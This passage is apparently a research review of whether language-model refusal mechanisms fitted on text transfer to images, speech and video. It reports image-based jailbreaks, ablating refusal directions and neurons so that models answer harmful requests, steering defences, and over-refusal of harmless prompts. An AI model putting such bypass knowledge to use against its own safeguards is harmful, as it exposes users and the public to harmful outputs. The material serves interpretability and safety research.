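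These two accounts conflict less than their names suggest, because they mostly describe different inputs. When the text states the harm, the model can recognize it whatever the image shows. Suppose the second coordinate in the example tracks harm recognition. A refused text request could then sit at (3, 3), the same request with an image, which the model answers, at (1.5, 3), and a harmless request with an image at (−0.5, 1). The answered harmful request is on the wrong side of the refusal boundary, as Zou and colleagues found, and is distinct from both other groups, as Wei and colleagues found. This arrangement is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that harm recognition and refusal are separate in text. When only the image carries the harm, the model may recognize less of it, which would make the groups harder to separate.

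The jailbreak direction also affects prompts that pair harmless wording with a harmful picture. Wei and colleagues fitted the direction on prompts with harmful wording, then applied it to these prompts. The share of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 67.0% to 35.3% on the HADES benchmark and from 67.2% to 19.1% on MM-SafetyBench. This suggests that written and pictured harm share a late stage of processing. However, the pictures also had harmful keywords printed on them, so the model may have been reading text.

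The size of the shift also depends on the picture. As Wei and colleagues removed noise from images related to the request, the activations moved further along the jailbreak direction and the rate of harmful answers rose, which wouldn't happen if the offset were constant. This dependence on the picture would also explain why subtracting the blank-image offset works much better on some datasets than on others. The subtraction worked very well for Liu and colleagues, whose photographs had little to do with the requests. When Wei and colleagues reran it on HADES with related images, harmful answers fell only from 77.3% to 73.8%. In the rerun, the subtraction also cut the model's score on MME, a test of visual ability, from 1,755 to 680, although Liu and colleagues had found little loss on other tests.

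### Which layers fail to respond

All of the measurements so far come from the last token of the prompt. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, also looked at the image tokens, and asked where in the network refusal begins. They collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, blood, pornography, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes, generated a caption for each, and asked three models to describe the harmful content. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful response for 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the pictures of guns. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, the figures were 51.9% and 2.0%, and for InstructBLIP 39.3% and 0.8%. On captions, each model did about as well as its original backbone, so training on images had not erased refusal in text. (Describing a photograph of a beer is hardly a safety failure, but the gap was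 just as wide for weapons.)

To find the layers that start a refusal, Xu and colleagues converted the activation at each layer j into word probabilities, as if the model stopped there, and computed how much each word had gained since the layer before:

D_j(word) = log [P_j(word) / P_(j−1)(word)]

On this measure, refusal begins at the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gains more than any other word. The prompt told the models to apologise if the content was harmful, which makes the signal easier to find. Attention to the harmful words in the caption peaked in the same layers, and blocking that attention there reduced refusals more than blocking it in other layers.

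Xu and colleagues argue that harmful images fail to trigger refusal because, in these layers, the average image token is too unlike the average token of its caption. They judged the similarity low by comparing it with the score that CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, gave the same pairs, but cosines from two different models are not on a common scale. Their intervention is better evidence. They added the average caption activation to every image token, and the models refused more harmful images, with the largest gains in the layers that start refusal in text. These layers can therefore still start refusal while the model is processing an image. But the caption's activations already represent the harm in textual form, much as if someone had typed the caption into the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the image's own activations could trigger these layers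 if they were better aligned with the caption's.

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) converted each layer's activation into scores over the vocabulary, then measured the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector that marks refusal words such as "sorry" and "unable". Indirect jailbreak prompts still produced this refusal signal, but it was weaker than for direct harmful requests and peaked in later layers. The peak came even later when the jailbreak included a generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

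However, direct harmful requests kept a strong refusal signal even with a related image, so the image alone didn't cause the delay, and indirect wording accounts for much of the difference. The measure also detects refusal only once the activation resembles a refusal word, so it could miss a decision that the model represents in some other form several layers earlier.

In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the signal best separated harmful from harmless prompts in layers 16 to 29. Increasing the weights of these layers by 20% raised refusals from 33 to 49 on a set of harmless requests that contained alarming words and were each paired with a harmless image. These layers therefore influence refusal when a prompt includes an image, but the experiment measured over-refusal, not recognition of harmful images.

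The findings about layers are compatible. If image tokens provide too little signal to the layers that normally start refusal, an apology may gain probability later, or never gain enough for the model to refuse. Xu and colleagues put all the harmful content in the image, which is the harder case, and found almost no refusals. Jiang and colleagues included prompts with harmful words and found a weak, late signal.

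### Newer models and offsets in the other direction

Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5 and other models from the same period, which had little or no safety training on images. The problem is much smaller in recent models. When Wei and colleagues paired HADES prompts with related images and printed keywords, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 84.9% of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 11.1%, and Qwen3-VL-8B to 2.4%.

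In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared text prompts with image prompts of the same meaning in two LLaVA models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. In the Qwen and Llama models, refusals of harmful prompts fell from about 80% for text to below 50% for images. The team fitted a boundary between the activations of harmful and harmless text prompts, and most harmful image prompts fell on the harmless side. When the team shifted the activations of image prompts to the harmful side, the models refused even harmless prompts, which suggests that the refusal mechanism still works with images.

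*MMAligner* also checked whether the models had misunderstood the pictures. When the models didn't refuse a harmful image prompt, 83% to 98% of their answers at least partly addressed the harmful request. The models had therefore understood what the user wanted, which counts against the idea that all harm in pictures goes unnoticed. However, a model could understand a request well enough to answer it without registering that it is harmful.

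Video seems to behave similarly. In *V-DEAL* (2026), prompts with a harmful video and a harmless question scored higher along the refusal direction than harmless text, but usually lower than harmful text. The comparison doesn't include a harmless video, so some of the increase could come from the presence of a video rather than its content.

Adding an image makes some models more likely to refuse requests. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to harmless requests that sound harmful. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini, but hardly changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also rose by about 30 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B, which the team ran itself without a moderation filter. Larger blank images raised that model's refusals further, but adding the same number of text tokens did not.

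Ordinary requests were almost unaffected in three of the four commercial models, as they would be with a positive offset. With an offset of +0.7, an ordinary request moves from 1 to 1.7 and the model still answers it, but a borderline request moves from 1.6 to 2.3 and the model refuses it. The study measured only behaviour, so the offset is just one possible explanation.

Adding an image can make one model refuse less and another model in the same family refuse more. Li and colleagues found that a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals of harmful text from 90.7% to 76.9%, whereas any image, even a blank one, raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%. D'Incà and colleagues note that the image-specific part of an activation can point towards refusal whether or not the input is safe, which is one reason to re-centre image activations before steering them. The finding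 that images push activations towards safety therefore applies to particular models, most of them old, and not to vision-language models in general.

### What would rule out a shared mechanism

Comparing activations can show that a direction correlates with refusal, but not that the model uses it to refuse. Researchers can project any activation onto the text refusal direction, including activations that have no effect on whether the model refuses. If a harmful picture scores low on that direction and the model answers, an offset may have pushed the picture's activation below the refusal boundary. But a model with a separate, badly trained mechanism for images would give the same low score, as in the last row of the table. A new probe wouldn't distinguish these two cases either.

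Refused images would be more informative than answered ones. If a model reliably refused harmful images whose activations stayed on the harmless side of the text boundary, even after allowing for the offset, something other than the text direction would have to be causing the refusals. The evidence would be stronger if the refusals survived ablation of the text direction but stopped when researchers ablated a direction fitted on images. A shared mechanism would also be less likely if harmful image prompts scored as high as refused text and the model still answered them, though a later block on refusal, like the persona that Zhong and Li studied, could have the same effect.

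None of these studies reports such a pattern. The interventions in *MMAligner* suggest that text and images share a mechanism, although steering can activate a mechanism that images don't normally use. The older models are poorly suited to the decisive test because they give very few refusals to explain. In every category, the three that Xu and colleagues examined avoided a harmful response for fewer than 6% of the pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B would be a better choice, since Li and colleagues found that it refused 42% of harmful images that came with a harmless question.

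## Carrying text refusal directions over to images and speech

To test whether an image's position along the text refusal direction affects the answer, researchers have fitted directions on text and then added or removed them while a model processed an image or a recording. The evidence for speech is stronger because the main speech study both adds and removes directions, while the main image studies only add them.

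### Amplifying refusal in image prompts

D'Incà and colleagues fitted a refusal direction at every layer using 100 harmful and 100 harmless written prompts. They then asked Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B to caption safe and unsafe images. Instead of adding the same vector to every activation h, they amplified the component that h already had along the unit refusal direction r̂:

h′ = h + α (h · r̂) r̂

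With α = 1, this doubles the component. The rule works well if unsafe images have a positive component and safe images a negative one, because it then pushes the two groups apart.

At most layers, steering made the models refuse more unsafe images than safe ones. But it also made them refuse many safe images, including 96.4% of the safe set at layer 10 of Gemma 3. This happened because image activations had a large positive component along r̂ whatever the image showed, so doubling that component pushed all of them towards refusal. In the two-dimensional example, where the boundary is at 2, a safe photograph might have a first coordinate of 1.6 and an unsafe one 1.9, so the model answers both. Doubling moves these coordinates to 3.2 and 3.8, and the model refuses both.

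D'Incà and colleagues estimated the part of the activation that comes from having any image at all by averaging the models' activations on 128 randomly coloured images. They then subtracted this average from every image activation. If the coloured images average 1.7 in the example, the safe photograph moves to −0.1 and the unsafe one to 0.2, so the sign now separates them. Eight coloured images worked almost as well as 128.

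Their full method, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), uses that sign as a gate. Once its scaling factor is worked out, the rule is approximately:

h′ = h + ρ r̂ if (h − μ) · r̂ > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

Here μ is the average for the coloured images, and ρ is the distance from the re-centred activation to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused prompts and one for answered prompts. MARS therefore steers any image that lies further towards refusal than a plain coloured image. MARS chooses the layer automatically, using only text prompts and the coloured images.

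| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Harmful videos refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | Not reported |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

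Re-centring is essential in some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images and 97.1% of the unsafe ones. Qwen3.5 had low over-refusal in the table, but its score on MMMU, a test of general visual knowledge and reasoning, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models kept their scores. The video benchmark pairs harmful videos with harmless wording and has no harmless videos, so the gains there could include over-refusal.

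MARS also worked in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful written prompts. D'Incà and colleagues therefore had to fit the model's refusal direction on those 33, but steering with it still raised refusals by 32 percentage points on HADES and 28 points on the captioning task. A model that seldom refuses in text can thus still provide a usable direction, although Qwen2.5-14B did not in Bashkir.

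### Do images push towards refusal or away from it?

Zou and colleagues, whose correction is called ShiftDC, found that images push activations towards the side that the model treats as safe, while D'Incà and colleagues found image activations on the refusal side. Zou and colleagues studied mostly LLaVA-1.5 and its contemporaries, and compared each image prompt with a version that replaced the image with a caption. D'Incà and colleagues studied much newer models and measured the angle between the image activation and r̂, without comparing it to a text version of the same request.

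An activation can be at a small angle to the refusal direction even if the image hasn't pushed it towards refusal. In the two-dimensional example, the average answered text prompt, at (1, 1), has a cosine of 0.71 with the refusal direction. In D'Incà and colleagues' plot of Gemma 3, images do fall towards the refused text prompts, but the plot covers only one layer and two dimensions.

Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the safe images. This is puzzling if its representations of images lie that close to those of refused text, because the model would be answering despite an apparent refusal signal. Perhaps the general effect of an image happens to overlap with r̂, and later layers discount it. If so, the model's threshold for refusing images differs from its threshold for text, even if the same later layers handle both.

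Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared the activation shifts caused by images with a text refusal direction in five models, at three layers each. Harmless and jailbreak images shifted activations in similar directions, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.99 between their average shifts. The image shift overlapped with the text refusal direction in all 15 cases, with an average cosine of 0.35. The effect of having an image in the prompt therefore isn't independent of refusal, which is why steering along a text refusal direction can fail to separate the two.

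In these models, the image shift seems to weaken refusal. When Yin and colleagues added images to harmful prompts that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused as text, the model refused 15.9% of them. Subtracting the average shift at layer 16 raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%. Subtracting the shift increased refusals more than subtracting the random vector in 13 of the 15 cases. But the size of the effect depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. The average gain across the 15 cases was 41 points when refusals were identified by searching for refusal phrases, but only 8 points when a language model judged the answers, because the judge already counted most of the answers from before the subtraction as refusals.

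### Removing the direction from speech models

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) ran the more informative test, ablation, on five speech models. They used a synthetic voice to convert 588 harmful requests in 14 categories to speech. They paired each request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how security staff contain it. At each layer they tested, they computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless recordings, ablated that direction at that layer only, and measured how much the model still leaned towards refusing.

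Their measure is the refusal margin. If z is the score that the model gives a possible first token of its answer, then:

G = log Σ e^z over refusal openers − log Σ e^z over compliance openers

The refusal openers include "I'm" and "Sorry", and the compliance openers include "Sure" and "Here". G is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal openers' total probability to the compliance openers' total probability. When G is 0, the two groups are equally likely. Qwen2.5-Omni's average G on harmful speech was 6.85, a value at which refusal openers are about 940 times as likely as compliance openers.

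A direction fitted on requests about drugs might not work on other topics. Foo and Lee therefore fitted their directions on ten categories and tested them on the other four: drugs, hacking, biological and chemical threats, and fraud. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10, to −0.25, where the model is slightly more likely to start complying than refusing. Ablating the corresponding direction at the projector lowered it by 0.013. Within the backbone, the drop was only 0.10 at layer 8, peaked at 9.19 at layer 17, and was still about half its peak at layer 26 of 28. The other four models also showed the largest effects in the middle and later layers of the backbone.

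The audio pathway still matters, despite the result at the projector. When Foo and Lee set the audio encoder's output to zero, the margin fell by 4.7. They fitted the projector direction on activations averaged over the whole recording. A spoken request is usually harmful because of how its words combine, and a single direction in the averaged activations may not capture that. The most natural reading is that the projector passes on what someone said and the backbone detects that it is harmful.

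Foo and Lee also passed the same prompts to the backbone as text and fitted a second direction there. Ablating this text direction on speech inputs had 0.99 times the effect of ablating the speech direction. On text inputs, ablating the speech direction had 0.73 times the effect of ablating the text direction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.76. The large effect of the text direction on speech suggests that refusal of speech does not use a separate mechanism. Speech in Qwen2.5-Omni behaves much like another well-resourced language, since the English direction also works in those languages.

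It is less certain how much of this concerns harm. The harmless requests came from templates, whereas the harmful ones were ordinary commands, so the direction partly represents the form of the prompt. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction using natural harmless prompts from the XSTest test set, the effect at layer 16 fell from −7.10 to −1.79, which was still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8. Some of the fall may have occurred because XSTest's harmless prompts sound harmful. If they partly activate refusal, subtracting their average also removes some of the refusal signal. The transfer figures come from the original templates, so part of what transferred between text and speech could be prompt form.

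A lower margin also didn't always change what the models wrote:

| Model | Harmful speech refused | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

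Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with such high margins that these changes would leave both above 0, which could explain why they kept refusing. This calculation is rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, and because Foo and Lee fitted Audio Flamingo 3's direction on the same prompts they tested. They also ablated the direction at one layer at a time, while Arditi and colleagues ablated it at every layer. After a single-layer ablation, later layers can write the direction back into the residual stream, so the 0% for DeSTA2.5 is weak evidence that it refuses spoken requests through another mechanism.

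An earlier study seems to contradict Foo and Lee. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, fitted two directions on speech in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and adding either of them made attacks succeed more often. One direction ran from the average harmful request to the average safe one. Its failure is expected, because adding it moved harmful requests towards the harmless side, which is the opposite of adding a refusal direction. The other direction ran from answered harmful requests to refused ones and should have worked. Lin and colleagues blame the wide gap between harmful and safe speech in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that keeps similar points together, but distances between groups in such plots are unreliable.

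They then derived a vector from textual refusals such as "I cannot assist with that" and removed from it the directions in which safe requests vary most. This vector increased refusals of harmful speech while preserving most answers to harmless speech. So a text direction worked in models where directions fitted on speech had failed, which is at least compatible with the near-complete transfer from text to speech in Qwen2.5-Omni.

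### Is the model just transcribing?

Foo and Lee used only recordings of written prompts read word for word, so the backbone may recover the words and then process them like any other text. DeSTA2.5 partly builds this in by inserting a speech recogniser's transcript alongside the audio.

Foo and Lee tested whether the transfer depends on shared wording by paraphrasing 47 prompts using few of the original words. Ablation had 75% as much effect on the paraphrased recordings as on the originals, so exact wording cannot explain most of the result. But a model can transcribe a paraphrase as easily as the original, so this control doesn't show whether the transfer depends on transcription.

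If the model internally transcribes speech into words before deciding whether to refuse, safety training on text would also cover spoken requests. It wouldn't cover a threat conveyed by tone of voice, or a recording in which the danger comes from a sound rather than words. All the speech was also synthetic, although the contrast between layer 16 and the projector held for three more synthetic voices. The closest visual equivalent of these recordings is a picture of a typed request, so we can infer little about photographs from this result.

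### Harm that depends on the image and the text together

Some harmful requests contain no harmful text. "How do I swap the components of this item?" becomes harmful when the image shows a gun, and sometimes the text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call the resulting failures cross-modal safety drift. In their pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text stated the harm, compared with 53.3% when the hazard depended on the image.

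The team read 200 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the answer ignored the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, the answer addressed the dangerous part but raised no safety concern. For example, the model identified a firearm and then gave tips on swapping its parts. A stronger refusal mechanism alone wouldn't help in these cases, because the model recognized the object but didn't treat the request as dangerous.

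Xiao and colleagues think the model gives too little attention to hazards in images. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention that went to text tokens, whereas the harmful parts of images received 2.98% of the attention that went to image tokens. These percentages are hard to compare because, even if attention were spread evenly, one harmful word in a ten-word request would get 10% and a gun that fills 3% of a picture would get 3%. The comparison also used text cases the model refused and image cases it failed to refuse, so it doesn't show that low attention caused the failures.

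Their steering experiment is more interesting because it acts earlier in the computation than the usual refusal direction. They subtracted the average activation on failed image prompts from the average on harmful text that the model refused, and added the result at different layers. Adding it at later layers raised the tendency to refuse both risky and harmless prompts. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, just before refusal normally builds up, it raised that tendency much more for risky prompts than for harmless ones.

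Xiao and colleagues interpret these earlier directions as a form of safety awareness that makes later layers respond to the risk. This would fit the shared-last-stage hypothesis well, as text would supply a signal that the image route fails to produce. A simpler possibility is that risky prompts already lie closer to refusal and need less steering to reach it. Even then, the model must represent some of the risk in prompts that it goes on to answer.

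These directions aren't a pure test of transfer from text, because they were calculated partly from image prompts. To turn one into a defence, the team also trained it on 300 risky image prompts and 217 harmless ones. On SIUO, a benchmark of individually harmless texts and images that are risky in combination, unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. Answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the improvement didn't come only from refusing more often. The model kept its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, but this is weak evidence because the 217 harmless training prompts came from MM-Vet. Its score on a second test, MME, also barely changed.

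ShiftDC, a correction designed for older models, removes the push away from refusal that images cause. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack success rate on another set of individually harmless texts and images rose from 56.7% to 86.5%. If images push Qwen3-VL towards refusal instead, as D'Incà and colleagues suggest, ShiftDC could easily make it less safe.

### Refusing because the image doesn't show enough

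A model should also decline a question that can't be answered from the image, even if the question is harmless. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied such refusals in InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each model, they split unanswerable questions into those it refused and those it tried to answer, and used the difference in means between the two groups as a direction.

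Adding this direction raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and instructions, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels did not have this effect. The models still answered all 704 requests to describe an image. The effect was much milder than a safety refusal direction usually produces. It was also fairly specific, since 43% to 82% of the new refusals cited missing evidence.

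Suresh and colleagues fitted the direction on image questions, so their experiment doesn't test transfer from text. The refusals they studied are closer to a visual version of the knowledge refusals that Son and colleagues studied. Those knowledge refusals shared a good deal with safety refusals in text, but nobody has yet shown whether refusals for missing visual evidence do too. Steering changed the response from an answer to a safety refusal on at most 1.1% of the questions. This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of refusal are separate, because the questions were harmless and gave the models little reason to mention safety.

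### Sycophancy and honesty

Nearly all the evidence on carrying safety directions from text to other modalities concerns refusal. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the closest visual study is *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026). It tested four vision-language models on chest X-rays paired with mismatched medical reports, and no model answered that the image contradicted the report. Steering InternVL2-8B along a direction for mismatches produced no such answers either, although "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. Eldagla and colleagues fitted this direction on pairs of images and reports, so the study doesn't test transfer from text. A probe could barely detect the mismatches, so the models may have failed to detect most of them.

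A transfer test for sycophancy would first need a baseline within text. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the directions for agreeing with false claims and for agreeing with opinions were nearly interchangeable in Gemma 3 12B, with a cosine of 0.84. They were not in Llama-3.1-8B, where the opinion direction could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points but the factual direction changed it by only 19. Partial transfer of a Llama sycophancy direction to images would therefore not be evidence of a separate visual mechanism.

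*The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing honesty. The team scored each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, by how well a probe on its output could tell answers supported by the context from made-up ones. The scores in Vicuna-7B correlated with those in its LLaVA descendants at 0.51 to 0.64, even when the team scored one model on text and the other on images. The correlation with an unrelated model, Mistral-7B, was close to 0, but this is a weak comparison because there is no reason to expect heads with the same number in unrelated models to do the same job.

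Choi and colleagues then used the text model's scores to decide which heads to amplify in the vision-language models, and the models' descriptions included fewer objects that weren't in the image. The gains were similar to those from scoring the vision-language models directly, so the text-derived intervention did transfer. However, this result is about whether an answer is faithful to its context, which is different from whether a model's answers match its beliefs.

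### Why steering can work on a mechanism that images don't use

Text-derived steering vectors can also improve abilities unrelated to safety. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, derived vectors for concepts such as counting and spatial relations from a text-only backbone. One of their methods averaged the activations on relevant words, such as "three" in "There are three apples", and subtracted the average for the other words. Adding the vectors to a vision-language model improved its accuracy by up to 7.3% on spatial questions and 3.3% on counting. A post of the same title reports that one model's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0% on a separate set of simple computer-generated scenes.

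An example in the same post illustrates the problem with steering evidence. The team showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a text vector for "red" to the image tokens. The model's answer was orange at moderate strength and red at high strength. The later layers therefore respond to a text vector placed among image tokens, but this doesn't mean the model had represented the original image as red. Similarly, if adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse a photograph, this shows that the model can refuse when given a photograph, but not that the photograph itself produces any signal along that direction.

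A vector derived from text can steer a model's response to images without resembling the vector that images produce. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), text-derived emotion vectors in Qwen3-VL had a cosine of only about 0.24 with vectors derived from photographs of faces. Adding the text-derived vectors at the image tokens still made the model much more likely to name the matching emotion, and they worked almost as well as the image-derived vectors. Later layers evidently respond to a wide range of inputs. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that vectors carried over from another modality usually need greater strength.

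Strong steering toward refusal can make a vision-language model refuse regardless of what the image shows. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to steer vision-language models into refusing questions on forbidden subjects. Without a gate, the steered model refused 95% of the forbidden questions and 97% of the permitted ones. With a gate, it refused only 0.5% of the permitted questions. Yang and colleagues also warn that steering at text positions can drown out the visual information.

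MARS avoids this to some extent, because it steers only the images that pass its gate. The gate works like a probe, and its success shows that, after re-centring, unsafe images lie further along the text refusal direction than safe ones do. The steering shows that the refusal stage still works when the prompt contains an image. Neither result shows that an image's position along this direction leads the model to refuse without steering. In Molmo2 it apparently didn't, since the model refused 0.2% of unsafe images before steering. A shared direction that the model doesn't use can still help a developer add a defence, but it isn't an existing refusal mechanism for images.

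Ablation could answer more of this question for images, as it did for speech. Some newer models refuse enough harmful images to make the test possible. When D'Incà and colleagues paired the harmful HADES images with neutral wording, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 62.0% of them and Qwen3.5 refused 65.3%, without steering. Those images have text printed on them, so a clean test would need to remove it.

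## Searching for the neurons and attention heads behind refusal

The steering studies don't show whether images normally trigger refusal through the text mechanism. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by searching ten vision-language models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, for individual neurons that cause refusal. They found 48 to 130 per model when the harm was in text, and at most nine when it was in a picture. Ablating the text neurons also made nine of the ten models refuse fewer harmful pictures, so refusing a picture in those models depends at least partly on the text mechanism, even though the difference in neuron counts suggests separate mechanisms.

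### How the search works

In this study, a neuron is a single channel in an MLP or in the output of attention. A model has roughly a million of them, so Li and colleagues screened them before testing any. They collected harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, then trained probes on activations at the last prompt token to distinguish the two groups. They kept the neurons that differed most between the groups, about 2,000 per model, and tested the 500 highest-ranked.

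A neuron can pass this screen just by responding to harmful topics, so the next step measures its effect on refusal. The team set one neuron to its average value on harmless requests, left everything else alone, and measured the change in the probability that the answer opens like a refusal:

ΔP = P(refusal opener) in the normal run − P(refusal opener) with the neuron changed

Changing almost any neuron shifts the output a little. The team therefore also changed 300 control neurons, one at a time, and compared each candidate with them:

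Z = (average ΔP for the candidate − average ΔP for the controls) / (standard deviation of ΔP among the controls)

If the controls lower the probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, a candidate that lowers it by 0.011 has a Z of 5. The team averaged across 250 harmful requests and accepted a candidate only if its Z was too high to be due to chance, given how many neurons they tested.

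To find backup neurons, Li and colleagues fixed the neurons they had already accepted at their average activations on harmless inputs and repeated the whole search, for three rounds in total. They found 76, 22 and then 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Gemma 4 31B they found 64, 29 and then 30, so there were probably more to find when the search stopped.

The visual search used the same procedure with 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images. Every image came with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity it showed, so only the image could make the prompt harmful.

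### Do models refuse what they read or what they see?

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark that pairs each of three kinds of question with each of eight image conditions, for each of 472 harmful requests. The question is the harmful request itself, the neutral request to list steps, or an unrelated harmless question. The image condition is no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, or the harmful request shown as typed text, handwriting or a poster. The table gives the average refusal rate across the ten models, with the range in brackets.

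| Question | Harmless photograph | Harmful picture | Harmful request typed in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% (77–100%) | 91% (68–100%) | 89% (68–99%) |
| Neutral | Not reported | 65% (10–93%) | 88% (62–100%) |
| Unrelated and harmless | 14% (2–37%) | 18% (4–42%) | 29% (11–60%) |

Refusal depends mostly on the wording of the question. The image usually mattered little when the question was harmful. When the question was harmless and unrelated to the image, a harmful picture produced only slightly more refusals than a harmless photograph. A model asked for the capital of France has no reason to refuse because the picture shows a gun, so this small difference is not necessarily a failure. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 42% of the time when such questions came with a harmful picture, but this must be compared with its 37% refusal rate with a harmless photograph.

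The neutral question is the best test of pictured harm, and nine of the ten models refused it at least half of the time, so they respond to harm in pictures when the question makes the picture relevant. All ten refused more often when the image contained the harmful request as text, probably because they read the text and processed it like any other request. Some of this difference comes from the test materials. A typed request for help with fraud is explicit, while a picture of fraud may show only two people at a desk. Li and colleagues also kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which favours refusals of text over refusals of pictures.

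Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of harmful pictures paired with the neutral question, but its thinking variant, which reasons before it answers, refused only 50.8%. When the question was also harmful, their rates were almost identical, at 98.1% and 97.5%. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the other thinking model in the study, had the lowest rate of the ten models in the neutral-question condition, at 10.4%. Reasoning may weaken refusal when the model has to infer the harm from a picture, but two models are too few to establish this. The low rates could also be an artefact of output length. The search pipeline capped outputs at 512 tokens, and if the benchmark used the same cap, some reasoning traces may have been cut off before the model could refuse.

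### What happens without the text neurons

The next table shows refusal rates before and after the team ablated each model's text neurons. The rates for harmful questions are averages over the eight image conditions.

| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Harmful question refused | Harmful picture with neutral question refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 84.8% → 12.8% | 62.1% → 37.6% |
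| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 93.0% → 6.0% | 56.3% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 98.3% → 87.2% | 89.2% → 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 97.0% → 70.0% | 88.7% → 63.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 98.3% → 90.3% | 93.4% → 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | 97.9% → 57.9% | 50.8% → 41.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 88.3% → 45.2% | 57.8% → 44.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 89.3% → 40.4% | 55.4% → 31.1% |
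| Gemma 4 31B | 123 | 0 | 98.4% → 71.7% | 89.1% → 62.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 72.5% → 7.5% | 10.4% → 10.6% |

The ablation lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points on text requests held out from the datasets used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a separate dataset. General ability barely changed. In some models, though, the ablation mostly removed the usual wording of a refusal. On the separate dataset, Qwen3.5-9B's use of stock refusal phrases fell by 30.5 points, but its refusal rate, as judged by another language model, fell by only 7.5.

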